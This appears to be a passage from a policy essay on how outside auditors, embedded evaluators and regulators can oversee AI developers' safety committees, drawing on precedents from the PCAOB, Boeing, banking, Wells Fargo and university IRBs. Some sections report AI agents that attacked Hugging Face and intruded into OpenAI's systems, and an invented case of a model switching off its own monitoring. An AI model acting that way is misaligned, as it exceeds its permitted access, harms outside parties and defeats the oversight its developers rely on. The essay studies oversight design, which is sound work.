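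The PCAOB's access appears to have lasted. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai and met Chinese regulators in Beijing, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). The 2022 inspections took place in Hong Kong, and National Law Review's *PCAOB Confirms Complete Access to Inspect and Investigate Chinese Auditing Firms* had described visits to the mainland as important to keeping the system working. But a chairman's visit is weak evidence of what inspectors can see on an ordinary day, and China Economic Review reports that Washington is examining the agreement more closely.

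The PCAOB's chair at the time, Erica Williams, said the access "was only possible because of the leverage Congress created". The timing supports her claim, though she had an interest in praising Congress. China refused access for more than a decade, then agreed to it 20 months after the Act became law, before any company lost its listing. The Act threatened companies that mattered to the Chinese government, which controlled access. It also left the SEC little discretion once three years had passed, so China could not rely on the SEC to back down. The pressure also led five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, to announce two weeks before the agreement that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange.

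A similar rule for AI would have to penalize the developer, since its safety committee may want to cooperate with an auditor but be unable to release the company's documents. The rule would work best if refusal automatically triggered the penalty, such as a halt to new government contracts after two incomplete audits. Negotiating with five developers might be easier than negotiating with China, but developers could also leave the market, as PetroChina did.

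### What METR could see at OpenAI

METR had no such leverage when it investigated the Hugging Face attack. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Compared with the PCAOB's inspectors in Hong Kong, they saw a great deal but had little control over what they investigated.

OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. The questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, what they did and why, and whether they collaborated or hid their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, 7 to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts the investigators read came from those days.

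The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but OpenAI supplied more data several times when they asked. They could not run the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents involved. According to METR's report, OpenAI had shut the model down and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

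OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the attack, which could have left out agents that behaved differently. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI handed over 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check how complete the collection was, METR took 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The auditor of a safety committee could similarly pick entries at random from the incident log and check whether each one reached the committee.

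METR had only OpenAI's word for some important facts. OpenAI attested that nobody had redacted the transcripts and that METR was not missing any critical steps between 26 June and 6 July. METR saw one transcript from before 6 July. None of the seven questions was about the on-call staff's decision to let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

OpenAI agreed in advance that METR could describe the scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and some details of how the main model was trained. METR opened the public version with a statement on redactions, partly so that it could still tell readers something was missing if OpenAI removed something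 important and the two sides could not agree on how to mention it in the text.

METR acknowledged that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions.

The inquiry could not establish whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and response were adequate. It also left out the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's systems, which continued after 13 July. OpenAI's own account covers more. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings. METR did not see OpenAI's account before publication and did not check it.

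A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air crashes. Failing that, the commenter wanted a law requiring such access after serious incidents. The agency can subpoena evidence and publishes its own findings, whereas METR had to negotiate for both. METR's terms would have been a poor basis for judging OpenAI's managers or its safety committee, but METR did not claim to judge them.

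### Trade secrets, security and legal privilege

Developers have good reasons to keep some information secret. A rival could save months of work by learning how a company trained its model, and a thief who stole the model could run it without safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research from at least two frontier developers. An auditor who works for several developers might also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally.

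Other industries have ways to share such information. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" may read the target's secrets in a "clean room" and keep them from colleagues who could exploit them. AI auditors could likewise work on the developer's premises or on its monitored computers, and different auditors could see different parts of the evidence. Auditors who leaked information could be sued and lose their accreditation. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested secure computing environments that protect both the model and the evaluator's tests, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

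These arrangements let an auditor read documents while limiting what it can disclose. METR, for example, read raw reasoning that it could only paraphrase in public. But a company could use this secrecy to hide something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues suggest sending the full report to the board, and in some cases to regulators, while giving the public a summary. They also want an independent mediator to settle disputes over access quickly, so that a company cannot delay the audit until after the release.

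A company has a much weaker case for keeping a committee's records secret than for keeping a model secret. The auditor mainly needs dates, names and a description of the fault, and the company can black out technical details that would help a competitor. Members may write blander minutes if they know an outsider will read them. A standard can require them to give reasons, and the auditor can ask about the discussion in private, but members will probably still have some of their frankest exchanges by phone.

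Legal privilege is harder to get around. In the United States, a company can usually keep its requests for legal advice and its lawyers' replies confidential. If it shows them to an outside auditor, it may lose that protection, and people suing the company could then demand them. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to withhold its lawyers' advice on whether a release would be legal. It has less reason to withhold the test results, because telling a lawyer about facts does not make them privileged.

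Companies sometimes try to extend the protection to accident investigations by having a law firm commission them. After hackers stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, its lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate. Customers sued, and in 2020 a court ordered the bank to give them the report, partly because the bank would have commissioned a similar one anyway. The same argument could apply to AI developers' routine incident reports.

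In 2006, Congress passed a law that lets banks show privileged documents to their federal supervisors without losing the right to withhold them from everyone else. A similar law could protect documents that a developer shows to an accredited AI auditor, which would remove one of the developer's better reasons for refusing to share them.

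## When staff resist, and when reviewers work inside the company

An auditor needs staff to describe what happened, because documents are rarely clear on their own. A safety committee needs staff even more, because they carry out its decisions. If enough employees threaten to leave, even a board with full legal power can be unable to enforce its decisions.

### OpenAI's board and staff in November 2023

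On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They did not need anyone else's consent. By Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. The signatories included the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the removal. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board that included only one of the four directors.

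Staff had money at stake because OpenAI had been about to let them sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion, and Altman's removal put the sale in doubt. The directors also explained very little. Helen Toner, one of the four, said the following May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Staff had not heard these examples from the board when they signed the letter.

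The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the removal for OpenAI. It concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but hastily, without warning the main people affected or conducting a full inquiry. It attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react if a committee delayed a model. An employee with $2 million in shares would lose $20,000 if a two-week delay lowered the share price by 1%, but could lose the full $2 million if the company collapsed.

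For OpenAI's removal of Sam Altman to last, an outside accreditor would have had to weaken Microsoft's offer, which let staff continue the same research under a different board. If accreditation had applied to any company that trained frontier models, Microsoft would have needed an approved oversight body before the new team could start. The accreditor could also have required an inquiry with written findings before the board dismissed anyone, so that staff could read evidence from someone other than the four directors. Even that might have failed, because many employees may have trusted Altman more. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose main power is to replace directors, could face a similar revolt.

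### Five reasons for resistance

Staff who obstruct a reviewer may have quite different reasons for it, and a remedy for one can be useless against another.

| Reason | What an employee might say | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| **Workload** | "I spent two days this week finding files for the auditor" | Give the committee its own analysts, and use records that staff already keep |
| **Secrecy** | "She audits our competitor next month" | Let reviewers read sensitive material only on site, and make them wait before working for a rival |
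| **Equity value** | "This delay is costing me money" | Pay the people who run safety tests in cash, and ban bonuses tied to release dates |
| **Distrust of the reviewer's competence** | "He doesn't understand what the test measures" | Send reviewers who can rerun the test, and let staff correct factual errors |
| **Disagreement about risk** | "If we wait, a less careful company will release first" | Publish the reasons for a delay, record dissent, and apply the same rule to competitors |

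Workload is the easiest reason for resistance to fix, and disagreement about risk is the hardest, because the employee may be right. A committee can listen to her and still delay the model, but it should expect to persuade only some of the staff. Managers may also hide their main reason, for example by citing trade secrets when they mostly want to protect a release date. An anonymous survey can help an accreditor learn which reasons are common before it chooses a remedy.

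### What staff can report

Employees are also the people most likely to know that somebody removed a warning from a committee paper. But until May 2024, former OpenAI staff who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign even though he believed the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the policy after journalists exposed it, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

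In July 2026, staff at AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in favour of slowing AI development. The letter showed outsiders that some insiders were worried. But an accreditor needs more specific evidence to fail a committee, such as an employee's account of who overruled a particular recommendation and when.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected some of these employees, those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to more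 than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and show the reports to officers and directors every quarter.

In the invented case of the model that switched off its monitoring, the tester could have trouble showing that 4 runs out of 200 posed a catastrophic risk. She would have a stronger case if the developer had promised in its published safety framework that the committee would see every recommended delay, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks. An accreditor could therefore extend the law's protection by requiring developers to copy its criteria into those frameworks.

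SB 53 does not list private accreditors or auditors among the recipients of protected reports. An employee who reports a concern to one of them instead of the attorney general has to rely on whatever protection other laws or the auditor's contract provide. Engineers outside the safety teams face a similar gap, although California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report suspected legal violations to the government.

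### The embedded evaluator pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) reproduces the text of the commitment, under which the evaluators would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Altman pledged the same level of access at OpenAI that day.

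Evaluators used to test mainly the last version of a model before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who works inside the company has a better chance of seeing such a problem early.

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. Accenture would therefore fail the test proposed in an open letter by a group of evaluators, who had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

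In October Anthropic then gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Reuters had reported days earlier that both developers wanted much more control over publication, so the evaluators seem to have gained something by negotiating.

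Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes three tiers of access that the company is creating for evaluators. METR is in the highest tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest, where evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. The company was also in early talks with Hugging Face.

OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are narrower. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, though it plans a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI with "scoped rules of access". Mother Jones points out that OpenAI acknowledged METR's assessment would cover less than METR had proposed. Goodfire's findings will go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good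 Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes all four agreements because nobody forced OpenAI to make them, but concludes that they do not meet Altman's pledge.

The rules on talking to staff matter most to anyone who wants to examine how decisions are made. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo may speak to. Head Topics reports that if another employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It also quotes the founder of a safety research group as saying that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

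These rules protect OpenAI from rumours and help Apollo avoid mistakes. The rules would also discourage an employee from reporting that a manager had hidden a test result, since OpenAI would learn that she had come forward. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

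### What the evaluators can publish and stop

METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public. On 5 November it published two reports from a separate project, begun before Amodei's pledge, in which it spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said the company's public risk report understated the acceleration.

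In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, a view that a timid evaluator could easily have left out.

Readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The project's terms let Anthropic remove any non-public information, a broader right than it has over the embedded team. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development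 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

That is a reasonable concern, but secrecy does more harm in AI than in a field with established methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model might escape human control. If experts can't see the evidence, they have to trust the evaluator's judgement, and they can't use the evidence to develop a standard.

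None of the published terms gives an evaluator stop authority. METR and the other evaluators can inspect and, within limits, publish what they find. If METR found a serious fault the day before a release, it could warn Anthropic's managers, but those terms would not oblige them to wait. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

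The team is also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says that six people cannot audit a frontier developer and will spend most of their time keeping up with its documents. The evaluators could have AI agents do much of the reading, as they did when investigating the Hugging Face attack, but they acknowledged then that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Six people could still follow a few release decisions closely, which would be enough to find out whether a safety committee receives its papers in time.

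### The Boeing unit that certified Boeing aircraft

In American aviation, some company employees act for the regulator. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that each new aircraft design is safe, but it has far fewer engineers than the manufacturers. For decades it appointed individual company engineers to make some of the safety findings, and they reported directly to the FAA. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorise a whole unit inside a company to do this work.

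Boeing received its authorisation in 2009. It selected, paid and managed the unit's members. When a member checked that a part met the safety rules, her signature counted as the FAA's. Roughly 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them. The arrangement gave the FAA expertise it could not afford to hire, but a member who delayed an aircraft also delayed her own employer.

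As Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA handed more of the certification to Boeing's in-house unit, which by November 2016 was responsible for 79 of the project's 91 certification plans. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor.

A committee of the House of Representatives published the final report of its investigation in September 2020. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. At least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, and the committee found no evidence that anyone had told the agency. The committee also obtained Boeing's 2016 survey of authorised employees. Of those who replied, 39%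 perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

A month before the committee's report, the FAA proposed fining Boeing $1.25 million over its South Carolina factory. The agency alleged that managers had put undue pressure on unit members there, and that some members reported to managers outside the structure the agency had approved.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 but kept it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act required the FAA to approve new unit members individually and assign them advisers from its own staff. It protected members' right to contact the FAA directly and introduced civil penalties for supervisors who interfered with them. The FAA also had to examine new safety-critical features itself before it could delegate their certification. The Act gave employees of aircraft manufacturers federal whistleblower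 protection.

Boeing reorganised the unit so that members answered to managers inside it. When the FAA interviewed 32 members in 2021, about a third still described pressure or other obstacles to their independence. The sample was small, and the reforms were recent.

The act also required an independent review by a panel of experts. They published it in February 2024, weeks after the cover of an unused doorway blew off a 737 MAX in flight. The experts had read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed more than 250 people. They found that the reorganisation had reduced opportunities for interference and retaliation, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and the rankings that determine who loses work first in a downturn. They also found a gap between what senior managers said about safety and what other employees believed, and that some staff hesitated to report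 problems.

The FAA could at least take work back from Boeing. After the crashes, it began issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new 737 MAX itself, and in 2022 it did the same for the 787. It did not let Boeing issue any of these certificates again until September 2025, and then only in alternate weeks.

An AI regulator with few experts might want to authorise developers' own safety staff in the same way. These staff would know the models, and if a release required their signatures, they would have some power to stop it, which METR lacks. But Boeing's experience suggests that a better reporting line only partly protects a reviewer whose employer still sets her pay.

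### Bank examiners who work on site

Bank examiners, whom Amodei cited as a precedent, can also work inside a bank for years, but the bank does not employ them. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, keeps teams of examiners at the largest ones. Banks fund the OCC through fees, but no bank can choose or dismiss its examiners. The examiners can read the bank's records, question its staff and require it to fix problems. If the bank refuses, the OCC can issue a formal order.

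Examiners who share an office with bankers for years may come to see problems as the bankers do. The OCC usually moves its lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Federal law also requires senior examiners to wait a year before taking a job at a bank they recently oversaw.

Even examiners with independence and legal power can be too slow to act. At Wells Fargo, staff under pressure to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers had not requested. In 2017 the OCC reviewed its own supervision of the bank and found that its examiners had known in January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the targets. They had raised the matter with the responsible executive but had not investigated it properly. Regulators did not fine the bank over the accounts until 2016, by which time staff had opened as many as two million without clear permission.

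Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential, so outsiders could not see the delay. Secrecy is easier to defend in banking because the OCC can act on its examiners' findings. An AI evaluator has no agency to act on its findings, so publication may be its only way to put pressure on a developer.

### Choosing an employer, a reporting line and a term

| | Boeing unit members | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic | Apollo's team at OpenAI |
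|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employer** | Boeing | The regulator | METR | Apollo Research |
| **Reports to** | Managers inside the unit, with direct access to the FAA | The regulator | METR | Apollo Research |
| **Length of stay** | No fixed limit | About five years for a lead examiner | Continuing | Four months |
| **Publication** | None | Normally none | Yes, with narrow redactions | Two reports, with redactions |
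| **Power to stop something** | Can refuse a signature that the aircraft needs | The regulator can issue an order | None | None |

The developer should not employ the reviewers, since Boeing's unit members remained exposed even after their reporting lines were reformed. A regulator is the strongest alternative employer if it can hire enough experts. A nonprofit such as METR can start sooner, but the developer can end the arrangement until a law requires embedded evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio reports that a California expert group was considering such a requirement. Without one, a contract could at least require the developer to give several months' notice and explain publicly why it is ending the arrangement.

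Reviewers should report to an outside body and have a direct route to the developer's safety committee. If they report only to the managers who run the safety tests, their warnings can disappear, as the recommendation did in the invented case. The outside body should also log when it receives each warning and how it responds, because warnings can get lost there too, as the complaints about Wells Fargo did.

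Because so few evaluators are available, rotation has to be gradual. A team of six could replace two members a year, so each person would serve for three years and four experienced members would always remain. Members who left could wait a year before taking a job with the developer.

Protection from retaliation has to cover both reviewers and the people who talk to them. Employees must be able to approach an evaluator without the company finding out, which OpenAI's terms with Apollo do not allow. California could extend SB 53's whistleblower protections to employees who report concerns to accredited evaluators. Someone outside the product teams should have to approve any pay cut or dismissal affecting the developer's own safety staff, since the panel at Boeing found that managers could still use pay and job security against unit members.

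A reviewer without a full veto could still have some influence over a release. The developer could agree that if an embedded evaluator objects in writing, managers cannot release the model until the safety committee has met, voted and recorded its reasons. This rule would apply even if the evaluator was wrong about the risk, and the committee could overrule the objection the same day.

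## Moving a board that refuses: four cases

A safety committee that overrules an evaluator may be right. But if the board ignores one finding after another, someone outside the company has to make refusing worse for the company than reforming. Outsiders have done this in the United States to a bank, a medical school, a university and an electricity company. Each institution's oversight of itself was part of the problem, as it would be at an AI developer whose safety committee learns about a release too late to stop it.

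### Wells Fargo and the asset cap

The wider cause of the unrequested accounts at Wells Fargo was that the bank let the heads of its businesses run them largely as they liked, and that serious problems did not reach the board. The Federal Reserve (the Fed), which supervises the bank's parent company, had identified weak risk management by December 2012. It spent the next five years sending confidential letters, according to *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Financial Services Committee. The letters changed little. In one from October 2017, the Fed blamed the directors for not making managers deal with the problems urgently enough.

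On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve issued a public order that barred Wells Fargo from growing its total assets beyond their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion. The bank could still take deposits and make loans. Every director had to sign the order. The Fed's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) announced that the bank would replace four directors by the end of the year. Paul, Weiss' *Implications of the Federal Reserve's Enforcement Action Against Wells Fargo* points out that the order itself did not require this.

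The Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018) set out how the bank could get the cap lifted:

1. Within 60 days, the board would submit a plan to improve its own oversight, and the bank would submit one for managing risk.
2. The Fed would accept both plans in writing.
3. The bank would carry them out, and an outside expert acceptable to the Fed would review the results.
4. The Fed would confirm in writing that the bank had met all the conditions.

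A second outside review would then test whether the improvements worked and would last. The Fed had to approve the scope of both reviews, a sensible precaution. When the consulting firm Grant Thornton examined the bank's sales practices under earlier orders from two other regulators, the bank withheld board minutes and the chief executive's emails, citing legal privilege. One of the firm's staff replied "we do not know what we do not know" when a regulator said they had heard that this had not affected the firm's conclusions.

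Wells Fargo expected to finish quickly. It had itself asked for the deadline of 30 September 2018 for the first review. In fact the process took more than eight years:

| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a plan accepted | February 2018 to February 2021 | 3 years |
| Carrying out the plan and completing the first outside review | February 2021 to September 2024 | 3 years 7 months |
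| The Fed's own checks, ending with the removal of the cap | September 2024 to June 2025 | 8 months |
| Second outside review and the end of the whole order | June 2025 to March 2026 | 9 months |

The Fed announced the last two steps itself, in Federal Reserve (2025) and Federal Reserve (2026). The dates for the plan and the first review come from unnamed sources cited in American Banker's *Wells Fargo wins Fed's approval for governance overhaul, sources say* and Reuters' *Wells Fargo sends Fed crucial review for lifting asset cap* (2024).

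The first three years were mostly wasted. In May 2018 the Fed rejected Wells Fargo's plans as so "materially incomplete" that its staff could not assess them. The bank sent new ones in October, after two extensions, and the Fed rejected those in March 2019. Another regulator told the committee's staff that the bank often submitted "a plan for a plan".

The bank's leaders concentrated on the cap instead of the faults behind it. In June 2018 the chief executive, Tim Sloan, emailed three directors about asking the Fed for more time, though his team thought it could meet the deadline. A new chief risk officer, Amanda Norton, was about to start, and he wanted her to review the plan first "to reduce the chance she will recommend any fundamental changes". He also thought the request would persuade the Fed that the bank cared about more than the cap. Two of the directors replied that his logic was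 sound. The following April, Norton warned colleagues of reports that staff were cutting corners on work the Fed's order required.

The cap was also fairly cheap at first. *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* reports that Wells Fargo estimated it would reduce 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million, less than 2% of the previous year's profit. The cap became more expensive as competitors grew. JPMorgan Chase's assets rose from about $2.5 trillion at the end of 2017 to $4 trillion at the end of 2024, while Wells Fargo's had to stay where they were. A restriction like this gives a board little reason to hurry in the first year unless the board expects it to last.

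The order also left in place a chief executive who had spent 29 years at the bank before he took the job in 2016. The OCC, which supervises the bank itself, had the power to remove him. In March 2019 it told the board that he was reluctant to hold senior executives accountable, but that it was not using that power. The board had just awarded him a $2 million bonus for 2018. He resigned two weeks after a hostile hearing in Congress. Charlie Scharf, an outsider, took over that October, and his team submitted the plan that the Fed accepted. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Two Wells Fargo Board Members Resign in Response to Congressional Pressure* describes how the chairs of the parent company's board and the bank's board resigned in March 2020, days before they were due to testify.

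Congress therefore deserves some of the credit, as do the OCC and the consumer finance regulator, which had their own orders against the bank. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee agreed with the Democrats that the board had failed to hold managers to account, and reported that the chair of its risk committee had resigned in January 2019 partly for that reason. But the Democrats wanted Congress to compel regulators to use harsher penalties, including breaking up the bank, while the Republicans thought better managers could fix it at its existing size. Scharf's record supports the Republicans on that point, though he had the cap to help him persuade colleagues.

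A change in politics might also explain why the cap ended when it did. Several regulators closed cases against Wells Fargo in the first months of 2025, according to Fidelity's *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*. Senator Elizabeth Warren had argued against even holding a vote on the cap, because the bank was still breaking rules against money laundering. But the bank had sent in its outside review before the 2024 election. Michael Barr, the Fed's head of supervision under President Biden, called the result "successful remediation to the required standard", as quoted in RegReport's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The Fed has not published the outside reviews, so others cannot easily check his judgement.

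### Johns Hopkins and the suspended studies

American universities that do medical research on people have internal safety bodies called institutional review boards (IRBs), which review each proposed study and can reject it, require changes or halt it. The Johns Hopkins case is the closest precedent for outside authority over an AI developer's safety committee, because the government acted on a failure in the IRB as well as in the laboratory.

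In May 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, inhaled hexamethonium in a Johns Hopkins asthma study. She died on 2 June. The researchers had missed old published reports that the drug could damage the lungs, and the IRB had approved the study without asking for enough evidence that it was safe to inhale. The federal Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) visited from 16 to 18 July and found that the IRB had not discussed most new studies individually at a full meeting. Relias Media's *Public says no such thing as too much regulation* reports 31 findings.

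OHRP could put pressure on an institution by suspending its multiple project assurance, a document in which the institution promises the government that it will follow the rules on human research. Suspension effectively stops any research that needs an IRB's approval, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Preserving Public Trust* (2001). On 19 July OHRP suspended the assurance covering most of Johns Hopkins, which affected about 2,400 studies with at least 15,000 participants. The university was receiving $277 million a year for human research from the National Institutes of Health alone, according to California Healthline's *Johns Hopkins University Ordered to Halt Human Research*.

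OHRP let existing participants continue in a suspended study if doing so was in their interest, which mattered to patients who depended on an experimental treatment. The suspension also did not cover the School of Public Health or the university's main campus, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2002).

The university called the suspension "unwarranted, unnecessary, paralyzing and precipitous", and the dean of the medical school complained of "draconian measures", News On 6's *JOHNS HOPKINS' studies involving human subjects suspended following healthy volunteer's death* reports. But the university also wrote a plan to create more IRBs, train their members and give participants clearer information about risks. OHRP restored the assurance on 22 July, three days after the suspension.

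Research resumed in stages. Low-risk studies could continue, while riskier ones needed another review, according to PBS NewsHour's *Johns Hopkins to Resume Research* (2001). CBS News reported that studies the IRB had never properly reviewed stayed suspended. The university also had to send OHRP monthly progress reports. OHRP also examined how the committees deliberated, and its reply to the first report raised a concern that the IRB chairs were dominating discussions.

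In August 2002, 13 months after the suspension, OHRP (2002) noted that the medical school had increased its IRBs from two to four, with a further one at its Bayview hospital. Each now had far fewer studies to oversee, and the university was continually training members and researchers. These changes improved how the committees worked, but they do not establish that fewer participants came to harm, which would be hard to measure because deaths like Roche's are rare.

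The three days at Johns Hopkins and the seven years at Wells Fargo aren't directly comparable, because OHRP and the Fed were waiting for different things. OHRP lifted its suspension when it had an acceptable plan and checked afterwards whether the university carried it out, while the Fed waited until the bank had carried out its plan. Measured from the penalty to an accepted plan, the university took three days and the bank three years. The university stood to lose most of its clinical research immediately, whereas the bank lost under 2% of a year's profit. OHRP also wanted fairly definite changes, such as more committees and proper meetings, while the Fed wanted a huge bank to manage all its risks differently.

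Roche's death might have led to the same reforms without a suspension, since the university had already brought in outside experts to review its research. A similar case at Duke University involved no death. In December 1998, federal inspectors on a routine visit to Duke's medical centre found that its IRB was meeting without enough members and keeping inconsistent records. After five months of talks, OHRP's predecessor suspended Duke's research in May 1999. Duke had an approved plan and permission to restart within four days, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Government halts Duke's human research* (1999). The suspension seems to have achieved what the talks had not.

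Regulators can also bring in a substitute for a failed committee. After a suspension at Virginia Commonwealth University, an independent company, Western IRB, had to reapprove each study before it could enrol new participants (VCU News, *OPRR approves VCU's revised MPA*). The university meanwhile trained its own IRB. If an AI developer's safety committee failed an audit, an outside panel could approve releases until the committee was ready to resume. The developer could keep operating, and the regulator would not have to judge every model itself. But Western IRB had already reviewed many studies for other institutions, and no comparable panel exists for frontier models.

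### The University of Virginia and its accreditor

In June 2012 Helen Dragas, who chaired the University of Virginia's governing board, told its president, Teresa Sullivan, that the board wanted her to resign. Dragas and the vice-chair had gathered support from other members privately, and the board had never met to debate or vote on the decision. Staff and students protested, and the state's governor threatened to ask for every member's resignation if the board did not settle the matter. On 26 June the board voted unanimously to reinstate Sullivan.

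The university's accreditor, the Southern Association of Colleges and Schools Commission on Colleges, then asked whether the board had broken its standards. One standard forbids a minority of board members from controlling the board. Another requires a university to publish a policy on the faculty's role in governance. The university argued that it had complied, but in December 2012 the accreditor put it on warning for a year, the milder of the two sanctions it can impose before removing an institution.

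The board adopted a rule that it could appoint or remove a president, or ask for a president's resignation, only by a majority vote of all its members at a meeting. The university also clarified how the faculty would take part in decisions. The accreditor sent a team to visit in 2013 and lifted the warning that December.

The protests and the governor brought about Sullivan's return almost six months before the warning, so the accreditor deserves no credit for it. The accreditor is more likely to have influenced the new voting rule, because the rule dealt with the fault it had identified. But the board had good reason to change its procedures after such a public embarrassment, and might have done so anyway.

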